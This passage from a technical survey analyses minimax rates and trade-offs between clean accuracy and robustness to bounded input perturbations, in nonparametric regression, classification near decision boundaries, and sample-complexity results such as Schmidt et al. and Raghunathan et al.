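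In general the adversary can reach at most $(2rM+2)^d$ cells. The largest of $k$ noisy errors grows only like $\sqrt{\log k}$, so having more cells to choose from helps the adversary very little. Peng and Yang's proof bounds the worst squared error within a neighbourhood by a quantity of order

$$h^{2\beta} + \frac{\log(2 + r/h)}{n h^d} .$$

These are the squared bias and variance of ordinary local polynomial regression, except that the variance has an extra logarithmic factor because the adversary can choose the cell.

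Peng and Yang choose a bandwidth of order $\max(r,\, n^{-1/(2\beta+d)})$. If $r$ is the smaller of the two, the logarithm is bounded and the bandwidth is the usual one for clean data. If $r$ is larger, the bandwidth grows in proportion to $r$. The squared bias becomes $r^{2\beta}$, which is no larger than the attack term, and the variance falls. For $\beta > 1$, the bandwidth starts to grow only when $r$ is well above the critical radius. With $\beta = 2$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 1$, the attack term dominates from $r = 0.06$, but the bandwidth stays at 0.25 until $r$ exceeds 0.25.

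This choice requires knowing both $\beta$ and $r$. To avoid needing either, the adaptive version divides each side of the cube into about $n$ cells and chooses a bandwidth for each cell from the data by Lepski's method. The method selects from a grid the largest bandwidth whose fit agrees with the fits at all smaller bandwidths $h'$, up to a tolerance of order $\sqrt{\log n/(nh'^d)}$. A larger disagreement suggests that the wide window has started to blur $f$.

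The adaptive estimator's adversarial risk is at most of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + \Bigl(\frac{\log n}{n}\Bigr)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)} ,$$

so not knowing $\beta$ and $r$ costs a logarithmic factor in the clean term and nothing in the attack term. Peng and Yang leave open whether the logarithm is avoidable. Without an attack it is, because other methods adapt to $\beta$ at the full clean rate. The tolerance also includes a constant that the theorem only requires to be large enough, so a user would still have to choose it.

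### Does robustness cost clean accuracy here?

The inequality for $R_A$ answers this question for rates, by a deduction that goes a step beyond Peng and Yang's theorems. The worst error within a neighbourhood is at most the largest error anywhere in the cube, so

$$R_A(\hat f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{x}\bigl|\hat f(x)-f(x)\bigr|^2 + C\,r^{2\min(1,\beta)}$$

for some constant $C$. Take an estimator whose expected squared largest error has the optimal order, $(\log n/n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Its clean risk is no larger than that, and its adversarial risk exceeds it by at most the attack term. The estimator is therefore within a factor of order $(\log n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ of both optimal rates, at every attack radius, although its construction does not involve $r$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = d = 1$, this factor is about 3.6.

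Peng and Yang conjecture that some local estimators with optimal largest error attain the adversarial rate exactly. For their own piecewise estimator, the bound from the previous subsection is enough to remove the logarithm. Keep the clean bandwidth $h_0 = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ whatever the attack radius. The worst squared error within a neighbourhood is then at most of order

$$h_0^{2\beta}\,\bigl[1 + \log(2 + r/h_0)\bigr].$$

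If $r \le h_0$, the bracket is bounded and this is the clean rate. If $r > h_0$, let $t = r/h_0$. The attack term is then at least $t^{2\min(1,\beta)}\,h_0^{2\beta}$, which grows as a power of $t$, while the bracket grows only logarithmically in $t$, so the extra factor does not change the rate. One estimator with one bandwidth therefore attains both minimax rates exactly, and the two rates do not conflict.

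The theorem on the adaptive estimator supports the same conclusion, up to a logarithmic factor. The estimator does not use $r$, and its guarantee holds for every radius from zero up to any fixed limit. But the result depends on the class of functions. Hou and colleagues prove that no single estimator can attain the rate at every radius for Sobolev spaces rough enough to contain unbounded functions.

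Peng and Yang nevertheless recommend making the bandwidth proportional to $r$ when the attack is strong, to maintain the optimal adversarial rate. Their theorem shows that this wider bandwidth is sufficient, but the calculation above shows that it is not necessary. It also reduces clean accuracy. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\beta = d = 1$, $r = 0.2$ and all constants set to 1, the clean bound $h^2 + 1/(nh)$ is 0.020 at the clean bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.045 at the recommended 0.2. If $r$ stays fixed while the sample grows, the worst-case clean risk levels off at order $r^{2\beta}$ at the wider bandwidth but goes to zero at the clean bandwidth. This loss of clean accuracy comes from the choice of bandwidth, although someone comparing the two estimators might conclude that robustness requires it.

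A careful choice of estimator avoids the trade-off in rates, but not every accurate estimator is robust. The estimate with 50 spikes, for example, has a very low clean risk but is not robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) also finds that estimators that fit noisy responses exactly have extra adversarial risk over the same Hölder class.

### Where the constants still conflict

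The wave from the lower bound shows how a population conflict can persist when the rates agree. If $\beta = 1$ and the wave has slope 1 where it climbs, its height is $2r$. We compare three rules: the wave itself, a wave with half the swing around the same middle height, and a constant at that middle height. For uniform inputs, away from the ends of the interval, the risks are as follows.

| Rule | Clean risk | Adversarial risk against $f(x)$ |
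|---|---|---|
| The true wave | 0 | $0.67\,r^2$ |
| Half the swing | $0.17\,r^2$ | $0.58\,r^2$ |
| Constant at the middle height | $0.67\,r^2$ | $0.67\,r^2$ |

Halving the swing lowers the adversarial risk by an eighth and raises the clean risk above zero. Both changes are proportional to $r^2$, the order of the attack term, so they do not show up in the rates. A wider bandwidth also flattens the fitted function, so it might improve the constant in the adversarial risk even though it does not improve the rate.

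For some functions the two rules differ by much more than an eighth. Let $f$ be zero except for small triangular bumps with slope 1, each 0.01 wide and 0.005 high, spaced 0.2 apart, and let $r = 0.1$. Every input is within $r$ of a peak, so the true function has an adversarial risk of about 0.000025. Always predicting zero misses the bumps, but an attack cannot change the prediction, so the risk is about 0.0000004 with or without an attack, nearly 60 times lower. The minimax rate does not reflect this conflict because both risks are tiny compared with $r^2 = 0.01$, the order of the risk for the hardest functions in the class.

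## Classification near the decision boundary and the proven trade-off curve

In regression over smooth functions, a single estimator can achieve both the best clean rate and the best adversarial rate. In classification over similar function classes, however, there is a range of attack radii for which every classifier that achieves the best clean rate has a suboptimal adversarial rate. This conflict arises at the decision boundary.

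### Splitting adversarial risk in two

An attack can succeed because the classifier already mislabels the clean input, or because it labels the clean input correctly and some nearby point incorrectly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the adversarial risk of a classifier $g$ as the sum of these two probabilities:

$$L_r(g) = L_0(g) + P\bigl(g(X) = Y \text{ and } g(x') \ne Y \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } X\bigr).$$

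They call the last term the boundary error. In their example, which resembles the earlier sine-wave example, the label alternates between stripes of width $r$. The Bayes classifier has zero clean risk but a boundary error of 1, while a constant rule has a clean risk of 1/2 and zero boundary error. The TRADES training method is based on this decomposition and uses a penalty as a surrogate for the boundary error.

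The boundary error depends on the labels as well as on the classifier, which makes it awkward to use in deriving rates. A different team, Zhang and colleagues (2026), therefore work with boundary susceptibility $B_r(g)$, the probability that $g$ gives both labels within the attack radius of a random input. For a fixed classifier it depends only on where the inputs lie. Let $\mathcal E_0(g)$ be the excess clean risk of $g$, and let $\mathcal E_r(g)$ be its adversarial risk minus the Bayes classifier's clean risk. Then

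$$\tfrac12\bigl\{\mathcal E_0(g) + B_r(g)\bigr\} \;\le\; \mathcal E_r(g) \;\le\; \mathcal E_0(g) + B_r(g).$$

To prove this, fix an input $x$ and write $\Delta = |\eta(x) - \tfrac12|$. The Bayes classifier is wrong there with probability $\tfrac12 - \Delta$.

- If $g$ gives only one label within the attack radius, the attack changes nothing. The adversarial excess equals the clean excess, which is $2\Delta$ if $g$ disagrees with the Bayes classifier and 0 otherwise.
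- If $g$ gives both labels, the adversary always succeeds, so the excess is $1 - (\tfrac12 - \Delta) = \tfrac12 + \Delta$. Such an input adds 1 to the susceptibility and at most $2\Delta$ to the clean excess, a total between 1 and $1 + 2\Delta$. The actual excess is at least half of this total and at most 1.

Averaging over inputs gives the inequality. For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, $\eta(x) = x$ and $r = 0.05$. The Bayes threshold at 0.5 has zero clean excess and a susceptibility of 0.10. Its adversarial excess is 0.0525, because the two labels are almost equally likely near the boundary, so the threshold already misclassifies nearly half of the exposed inputs without an attack.

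### The margin condition

The cost of an attack depends on how much probability lies where $\eta$ is close to one half. The margin condition limits this amount:

$$P\bigl(|\eta(X) - \tfrac12| \le t\bigr) \le C\,t^{\alpha} \quad\text{for all } t > 0.$$

The margin condition, with exponent $\alpha$, requires roughly that $\eta$ "moves gracefully away from 1/2" (*Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, 2014). The line $\eta(x) = x$ has $\alpha = 1$, and 2% of uniform inputs have $\eta$ within 0.01 of one half. The flatter curve $\eta(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14(2x-1)|2x-1|$ has $\alpha = 1/2$, and the share is 20%.

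Smoothness limits how large $\alpha$ can be. If $\beta \le 1$ and $\eta$ crosses one half, then $\eta$ stays within order $s^\beta$ of one half within distance $s$ of the crossing, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/\beta$. If $\alpha$ were larger, $\eta$ could not cross one half inside the cube, so a constant rule would be best at every attack radius. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume $\alpha\min(1,\beta) \le 1$. They also assume that $\alpha\beta \le d$ and, as in the regression results, that the inputs fill the unit cube.

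### Erase a small region or keep it

Suppose $\eta$ is slightly above one half along a line, except in a dip of width $h$, where it falls below one half by an amount of order $h^\beta$, about as far as its smoothness allows. A classifier can either follow the dip or ignore it.

A classifier can ignore the dip and predict 1 throughout. It then disagrees with the Bayes classifier over a width $h$, where each mistake adds order $h^\beta$ to the risk, so its excess clean risk is of order $h^{\beta+1}$. Or it can predict 0 in the dip, which creates edges and leaves a stretch of inputs of order $r$ around them open to attack. Every classifier therefore incurs a loss of at least order $\min(h^{\beta+1}, r)$, even if the statistician knows $\eta$ exactly. The two terms are equal at $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. For $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.01$, this is 0.1, ten times the attack radius.

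One dip costs no more than order $r$, but $\eta$ may have many. If there are $M$ dips of width $h$, a share $Mh$ of inputs has $\eta$ within order $h^\beta$ of one half. The margin condition requires $Mh$ to be at most of order $h^{\alpha\beta}$, which allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ dips. When $\alpha\beta < 1$, this number grows as the dips get narrower. With as many dips as possible at the width where the costs are equal, the total is

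$$M r \asymp r \cdot r^{(\alpha\beta-1)/(\beta+1)} = r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} .$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimax rate for the adversarial excess is

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + \psi(r).$$

The first term is the classical rate for clean classification, and the attack term $\psi(r)$ depends on $\alpha\beta$.

| Range | Attack term $\psi(r)$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\beta < 1$ | $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ | $\alpha = 1/2$, $\beta = 1$: $r^{3/4}$ |
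| $\alpha\beta = 1$, $\beta > 1$ | $r\log(e/r)$ | $\alpha = 1/2$, $\beta = 2$ |
| $\alpha\beta = 1$, $\beta \le 1$ | $r$ | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ |
| $\alpha\beta > 1$ | $r$ | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$, $d \ge 2$ |

The logarithm comes from a function that oscillates increasingly fast near a point, with one dip each time the distance to the point halves. Each dip wider than $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$ contributes an amount of order $r$, and there are about $\log(1/r)$ such dips. The attack term is at least of order $r$ in all of these ranges, because even a single straight boundary leaves a strip about $2r$ wide open to attack.

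Smoothness beyond $\beta = 1$ does not reduce the attack term in regression, but it can in classification, where it limits how much $\eta$ can dip. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the attack term falls from $r^{1/2}$ at $\beta = 1/2$ to $r^{3/4}$ at $\beta = 1$, and to $r$, up to a logarithmic factor, at $\beta = 2$.

If the smoothness differs between coordinates, the attack term uses the smallest exponent, because all the dips can lie along the roughest coordinate and the adversary can move the input in that direction. The clean term uses the harmonic mean of the exponents, as in regression. For two coordinates with exponents 1/2 and 1, and $\alpha = 1/2$, the clean term is $n^{-0.30}$ and the attack term is $r^{1/2}$. Raising the second exponent from 1 to 4 improves the clean term to $n^{-0.35}$ and leaves the attack term unchanged.

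### A wider bandwidth than in regression

The classifier that attains these rates divides the cube into cells of width $h$. In each cell it fits a polynomial to the 0/1 labels and predicts 1 wherever the polynomial is at least one half. Zhang and colleagues choose, when the smoothness is the same in every direction,

$$h \asymp \max\bigl(n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\; r^{1/(\beta+1)}\bigr).$$

The corresponding choice in Peng and Yang's regression work has $r$ in place of $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. For $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.0001$, the second term is 0.01 for classification and 0.0001 for regression.

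Narrower cells leave more boundary. A bias of order $h^\beta$ in the fitted $\eta$ flips labels only where $\eta$ is within that distance of one half, so it contributes order $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ to the clean excess. In one dimension, about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ cells lie in this ambiguous region, and each may contain a boundary that adds exposure of order $r$. When $\alpha\beta < 1$, the total exposure $r h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ grows as $h$ shrinks. Setting it equal to the bias term gives $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, the width at which erasing a dip adds as much risk as keeping it. Near a classifier's boundary, a small error in the estimate can put both labels within the adversary's reach, whereas in regression it adds only its square to the loss.

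In practice $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues choose the bandwidth with held-out data. They set aside about $n/\log n$ observations, fit the classifier to the rest with each bandwidth on a grid, and keep the one with the fewest errors under attack on the held-out observations. If $\alpha\beta < d$, the resulting classifier attains the minimax rate without the extra logarithmic factor in Peng and Yang's adaptive estimator. The statistician still has to specify $r$.

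### What a clean-risk budget allows

Zhang and colleagues then consider only classifiers whose expected clean excess is at most $\varepsilon$ for every distribution in the class, and find the lowest worst-case adversarial excess among them. When $\beta \le 1$, $\alpha\beta < 1$ and $\varepsilon$ is at least a constant times the clean minimax rate, this lowest excess is the clean minimax rate plus an attack term with three regimes.

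| Clean-risk budget $\varepsilon$ | Attack term |
|---|---|
| Tight: up to $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ | $r^{\alpha\beta}$ |
| Moderate: between the two limits | $r\,\varepsilon^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$ |
| Loose: above $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ | $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ |

The number of dips explains all three. Erasing $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ dips of width $h$ raises clean risk by $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the classifier erase dips up to a width of about $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$. In the worst case, $\eta$ has dips slightly wider than that, and the classifier has to keep most of them. Each dip it keeps exposes probability mass of order $r$, which gives the middle row. A larger budget lets the classifier erase wider dips, and fewer of these can exist.

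Under a tight budget, the classifier must keep even dips about as wide as the attack radius. The stretches exposed to attack then cover the whole ambiguous region, a share $r^{\alpha\beta}$ of inputs, so tightening the budget further exposes no more of them. Under a loose budget, the classifier has already erased every dip whose removal lowers its error under attack, so a larger budget does not help.

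When $d = 1$, $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $r = n^{-1/2}$, the best clean rate is $n^{-1/2}$. If the budget is also of order $n^{-1/2}$, the middle row gives $r\varepsilon^{-1/3} = n^{-1/2}\,n^{1/6} = n^{-1/3}$. Without a budget, the attack term is $r^{3/4} = n^{-3/8}$. The values below are for a million observations, with all constants set to 1.

| Requirement | Clean excess allowed | Adversarial excess |
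|---|---|---|
| Best clean rate | $n^{-1/2} = 0.0010$ | $n^{-1/3} = 0.0100$ |
| Best adversarial rate | $n^{-3/8} = 0.0056$ | $n^{-3/8} = 0.0056$ |

Both excess risks go to zero in both rows, but no classifier attains both optimal rates. Achieving the best clean rate multiplies the adversarial excess risk by $n^{1/24}$, which is about 1.8 at this sample size and would reach 10 only at $10^{24}$ observations. Other radii give larger factors. At $r = n^{-1/3}$, the factor is $n^{1/12}$, or about 3.2 for a million observations, the largest at this budget. The theorem does not specify the constants, which could easily matter as much as these factors. It proves that the two rates conflict, but not that the conflict is large in samples of ordinary size.

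### Where the curve applies

The curve describes the worst case over a class, and the worst $\eta$ has more and narrower dips as the attack radius $r$ shrinks. But if $\eta$ is fixed and has only a few dips, then once $r$ is small enough, the best classifier under attack keeps every dip, and the attack raises the error by only order $r$.

Zhang and colleagues prove the curve only if $\alpha\beta < 1$ and $\beta \le 1$, where $\beta$ is the smallest exponent if smoothness differs by direction. Outside this range, their upper bound for the cell-based classifier implies that the conflict in rates can disappear. Take two inputs with $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, and use the best bandwidth for clean data, $h_0 = n^{-1/6}$. The bound on the adversarial excess is then of order

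$$n^{-2/3} + r + (r/h_0)^2 .$$

For $r$ up to $h_0^2$, the last term is at most $r$, so this classifier attains both minimax rates. With a million observations and constants of 1, this holds for radii up to 0.01, while the attack dominates the risk once the radius exceeds about 0.0001.

### Simulations and breast-cancer data

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with 100 repetitions per setting. In one, they drew 400 observations from the flat curve with $\alpha = 1/2$ described above and chose the bandwidth by held-out error, measured either under attack or on clean inputs. Choosing it under attack gave a lower adversarial excess, with an advantage that grew with the radius, while the clean excess rose only modestly. Boundary susceptibility rose sharply when they chose the bandwidth on clean inputs. The true curve crosses one half only once, so any extra boundaries in a fitted classifier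 come from noise.

Another simulation capped the clean excess, using 3,000 observations and radii of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. In this simulation, $\eta$ rises through one half at $x = 0.25$, then dips below one half on two intervals, each about 0.10 wide, centred at 0.5 and 0.75. As the cap rose from 0.02 to 0.10, the lowest adversarial excess stayed nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off.

The formula for $\eta$ shows why. Ignoring the dips raises the clean risk by 0.016 and 0.032 respectively. Keeping either one exposes a stretch of length $4r$ and adds about $2r$ to the adversarial risk, which is 0.04 at the smallest of the three radii. Ignoring both dips therefore gives a lower adversarial risk at $r = 0.02$, provided the budget allows it. Keeping both would be better below a radius of about 0.008. The simulation thus reproduces the dilemma over dips at fixed radii, a population conflict,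 but does not test the rates in the theorem.

The comparison on real data used 569 breast-cancer cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant, with three measurements of cell nuclei rescaled to between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues split the cases 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained every method for an attack radius of 0.08 and averaged the test error over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08.

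| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-based polynomial classifier, vote over 11 data splits | 6.35% | 0.17 |
| Adversarial training of a neural network | 6.79% | 0.18 |
| TRADES | 7.01% | 0.19 |
| Nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 8.92% | 0.22 |
| Robust one-nearest-neighbour rule | 9.61% | 0.24 |

The lead over adversarial training is 0.44 percentage points, or about half a case in a test set of 114. The standard errors are also calculated as if the 100 splits were independent, although all reuse the same 569 cases. The gap to the two nearest-neighbour methods is more convincing. Averaging over radii mixes clean and attacked inputs, so these figures allow a comparison of methods but provide little evidence about a trade-off.

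### An attack that ignores the label

Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, obtain much smaller attack terms because their adversary is weaker. It moves each input in a random direction, or to the point within reach where the true $\eta$ most favours the wrong label. In both cases it chooses the move without looking at the fitted classifier or at the actual label. In the notation used here, their minimax rate is of order

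$$r^{\beta(1+\alpha)} + n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} .$$

For $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the attack term is $r^2$, compared with $r$ in the results of Zhang and colleagues.

Most of this difference depends on whether the adversary has seen the label. An adversary who has seen it can make the classifier wrong at every exposed input. One who has not can only switch the prediction to the less likely label, which raises the probability of error at $x$ by $|2\eta(x) - 1|$, almost nothing near the boundary. In the example with $\eta(x) = x$ and $r = 0.05$, the Bayes classifier's excess risk is 0.005 if the adversary ignores the label and 0.0525 if the adversary uses it. Whether accuracy and robustness conflicted in the regression example with noisy responses depended on the same distinction.

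For nearest neighbours, Xing and colleagues also derive the constants in the excess risk under perturbation, assuming that $\eta$ is smooth near the boundary and crosses one half with a nonzero slope. The excess risk is then the sum of a squared bias of order $(k/n)^{4/d}$, a variance of order $1/k$ and a perturbation term of order $r^2$. The perturbation term is $2d$ times as large under the attack based on the true $\eta$ as under random noise, or 20 times as large with ten inputs.

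The $k$ that is best for clean inputs, of order $n^{4/(d+4)}$, also gives the best rate under perturbation, so there is no rate conflict against this weaker adversary. The perturbation term does not depend on $k$. A poorly chosen $k$ only raises the starting error, which makes the same increase look smaller in comparison. This apparent drop in sensitivity has been described as a trade-off.

Xing and colleagues also prove that adding the same random noise to the training inputs brings no asymptotic gain at small radii. In a simulation with five inputs, the noise made the rule slightly worse for radii up to 0.5. It helped only under very large perturbations, lowering the excess risk from 0.138 to 0.116 at a radius of 3 with 64 observations.

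### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris and Murray (2026), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, proved that the region the most robust classifier labels 1 converges to the Bayes classifier's region as the attack radius $r$ goes to zero. With $d$ inputs, the distance between the two regions is at most of order $r^{1/(d+2)}$. This bound is weak in high dimensions. For example, it is 0.68 when $d = 10$, $r = 0.01$ and the constant is 1.

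*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* removes the dimension from the exponent. The distance is at most of order $r$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most of order $\sqrt r$ if it may have corners. In the same example, these rates give 0.01 and 0.1. Both bounds require the gap between the two class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

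The argument for smooth boundaries starts from the point of the robust region that lies farthest outside the Bayes region. Because the robust boundary cannot bend sharply inwards there, a condition that every most robust boundary must satisfy implies that the two class densities differ by at most order $r$ at that point. The gap between the densities grows with distance from the Bayes boundary, so the point must lie within order $r$ of that boundary. This is consistent with the earlier example of unequal Gaussian classes, where the robust threshold at $r = 0.01$ is 0.700 and the Bayes threshold is 0.693.

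In two dimensions, cutting off the tip of a corner of the decision boundary at size $s$ removes an area of order $s^2$ where the classes differ by order $s$, so it raises clean risk by order $s^3$. It also shortens the boundary by order $s$, which reduces the exposure by order $rs$. These two changes balance at $s = \sqrt r$, so a robust classifier rounds its corners at about that scale.

These distances also limit the loss of clean accuracy. With a smooth boundary, the two classifiers disagree only in a strip of width order $r$, and each disagreement raises the error probability at that point by at most order $r$. Within any bounded region, the most robust classifier's excess clean error is therefore at most of order $r^2$, much less than the order $r$ error that the attack adds. This is consistent with the proven curve. A gap that grows in proportion to distance corresponds to $\alpha =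 1$, and if the densities are also Lipschitz near the boundary, then $\alpha\beta \ge 1$, which is outside the range where Zhang and colleagues prove a conflict.

The same bounds hold with high probability for a classifier that minimises the adversarial risk on a sample, but the sample must be very large. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* requires slightly more than $r^{-2d}$ observations for smooth boundaries and $r^{-3d/2}$ for boundaries with corners. At $r = 0.1$, these expressions equal a million and about 32,000 with three inputs, and $10^{20}$ and $10^{15}$ with ten.

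## Whether more data closes the gap

Researchers separate the effect of a small sample from a conflict in the population by studying problems in which one rule is best, or nearly best, both with and without an attack. Any gap in such a problem comes from the sample or the training method, so more data may remove it.

### One sample for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct such a problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Two equally likely classes have Gaussian inputs with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its typical coordinate has size 1, and $\sigma$ is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. Each coordinate alone is weak evidence of the label, but together they separate the classes almost perfectly. If $d$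 is large, a statistician who knew $\theta$ would make hardly any errors, even if an $\ell_\infty$ adversary moved every coordinate by 0.25.

The estimator averages $y_i x_i$ over the sample to get the weights of a linear rule. Each weight is the true value plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On a clean input, the true part of the weights contributes about $d$ to the score. The noise in the weights multiplies independent noise in the input, and these products mostly cancel. With one sample, they leave a fluctuation of order $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which is a small fraction of $d$.

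As before, the attack can change the score by $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights does not cancel in that sum. When noise dominates the weights, the sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d/\sqrt n$, so the attack outweighs the signal unless $n$ exceeds about $0.64\,r^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $r^2\sqrt d$. The table shows the effect for $\sigma = 0.6\,d^{1/4}$, $r = 0.25$ and a vector $\theta$ whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

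| Coordinates $d$ | Clean error, one sample | Error under attack, one sample | Samples needed for 1% error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.3% | 72% | 5 |
| $10^6$ | 0.3% | 100% | 23 |
| $10^8$ | 0.3% | 100% | about 170 |

Other algorithms also need more samples as the dimension grows. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $n$ is below a constant times $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost one half. Their proof draws the coordinates of $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian. Given the sample, the best description of each class is then a Gaussian distribution, and the two classes have mirror-image centres. With few samples, every coordinate of these centres is smaller than $r$ in absolute value, so the adversary can shift both classes to the same centre, where the sample cannot be used to tell them apart. The bound is loose at realistic sizes.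 For $d = 10^8$ in the table's setting, its exact form guarantees an error of at least 45% only up to six samples.

Averaging more samples improves both clean and robust accuracy, so in this result a robust rule needs more data but does not lose clean accuracy. The result is also consistent with Dan and colleagues' finding that both excess risks fall as $1/n$ when the dimension is fixed.

### Binary features and spare room between classes

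The need for extra data can disappear under a different distribution. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is 1 or −1 and takes its class's typical value with probability $1/2+\tau$. Suppose there are 10,000 features and $\tau = 0.1$. A new input matches a stored example of its own class in about 5,200 features, with a standard deviation of 50, so comparing it with one example nearly always gives the right label. The same comparison, used as a linear rule, is wrong about 85% of the time under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of only 0.05.

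Linear rules need at least order $r^2 d/\log d$ samples to withstand attacks in this model, and none is robust at radii above $3\tau$, however large the sample. But rounding each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1, as in Nakkiran's construction, undoes any attack of radius below 1, so one sample is then enough for robustness too.

Experiments on images followed the same pattern. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

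Sample size also matters less when the margin between the classes exceeds the attack radius $r$. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data in dimension $d$ that some linear rule separates with a margin of exactly $r$. For some such distributions, reaching an error of 1% under attack takes at least order $100d$ samples, although finding a rule that is accurate without attacks takes fewer. If the margin is $r + \gamma$ for a fixed $\gamma > 0$, a number of samples that does not depend on $d$ is enough, because the learned boundary can tilt slightly without leaving any inputs open to attack.

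### Correct extra data that worsen the fit

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when the true function is perfectly robust. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), by the same team, explains the cause. The explanation concerns minimum-norm fits, which choose the shortest coefficient vector that matches the training data.

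Adding a correctly labeled training point can raise the clean risk of a minimum-norm fit. Suppose the response is a noiseless linear function of three features, and the first two coefficients are 1 and 0. Training on the single input $(0,0,1)$ determines the third coefficient, and the minimum-norm fit sets the other two to 0. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct response, 1, forces the first two coefficients to sum to 1, and the minimum-norm fit sets both to 0.5. This brings the first coefficient closer to its true value but makes the second wrong. If the first two features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances 1 and 10, the clean risk rises from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$.

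In general, let $v$ be the part of the coefficient error that the added points remove, let $u$ be the error that remains, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the inputs. The clean risk changes by

$$-\,v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v \;-\; 2\,u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v .$$

The first term is never positive. The second can be positive and large enough to outweigh it, because the fit minimises the ordinary length of the coefficients while the risk weights them by $\Sigma$. In the example the terms are −2.75 and +4.5. The second term is zero if all inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances. Enough data also removes the harm, because $u = 0$ once the training points span the whole space, which makes the second term zero.

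### The staircase

The same thing can happen with curves. In the 2020 version, the true function rounds $x$ down to a whole number, which produces a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest are slightly above one. The adversary can move an input only along its own stair, so the true function has no error with or without an attack. The estimator is a cubic spline that fits the training data with as little bending as possible.

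Suppose there are ten stairs, each 0.25 wide, at heights 0 to 9. Each of the last five receives 0.1% of inputs, and 0.1% of all inputs are not whole numbers.

1. A sample of 40 points usually covers stairs 0 to 4 and misses the rest.
2. Ordinary training draws a straight line through the sampled points. The line also has the right height at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so its clean risk is only about 0.00002. An attack can shift its prediction by 0.25, which gives an adversarial risk of about 0.06.
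3. Robust training also forces the curve to be flat on every sampled stair. Beyond stair 4, the curve with the least bending continues horizontally, so it predicts 4 where the truth is 5 to 9. Its clean and adversarial risks are both 0.055.
4. Once the sample covers every stair, the robust curve is right everywhere, while the straight line is still slightly wrong between whole numbers.

In a simulation, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust training made the fit less accurate on clean inputs when they had 40 observations and more accurate when they had 25,000. When they made the true function flat, robust training helped at every sample size, because it made the fit less sensitive to noise in the responses.

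With very little data, robust training can increase error even under attack. If the last five stairs each received 0.2% of inputs, the robust curve's risk would be 0.11, higher than the line's even under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this effect on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, with attacks that blurred the image or changed its lighting. It occurred with training sets of 20 or 50 images, and adversarial training helped once the training set was large enough.

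On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training also shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues increased the training set from one fortieth of the images to all 50,000. They extrapolate that more data would close the gap. But a gap remained at 50,000 images, the largest size they measured, and it could level off above zero.

### Letting an ordinary fit label new inputs

Robust self-training trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses that model to label more inputs, and then runs robust training on all the data. In the staircase example, the ordinary model is the straight line, which is accurate but not robust. The line gives unlabelled inputs from stairs 5 to 9 almost exactly the right heights, and robust training then flattens the curve around them.

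For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this procedure never has a higher clean risk than the ordinary fit it starts from, and that its adversarial risk equals its clean risk. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs and attacks that never change the true response.

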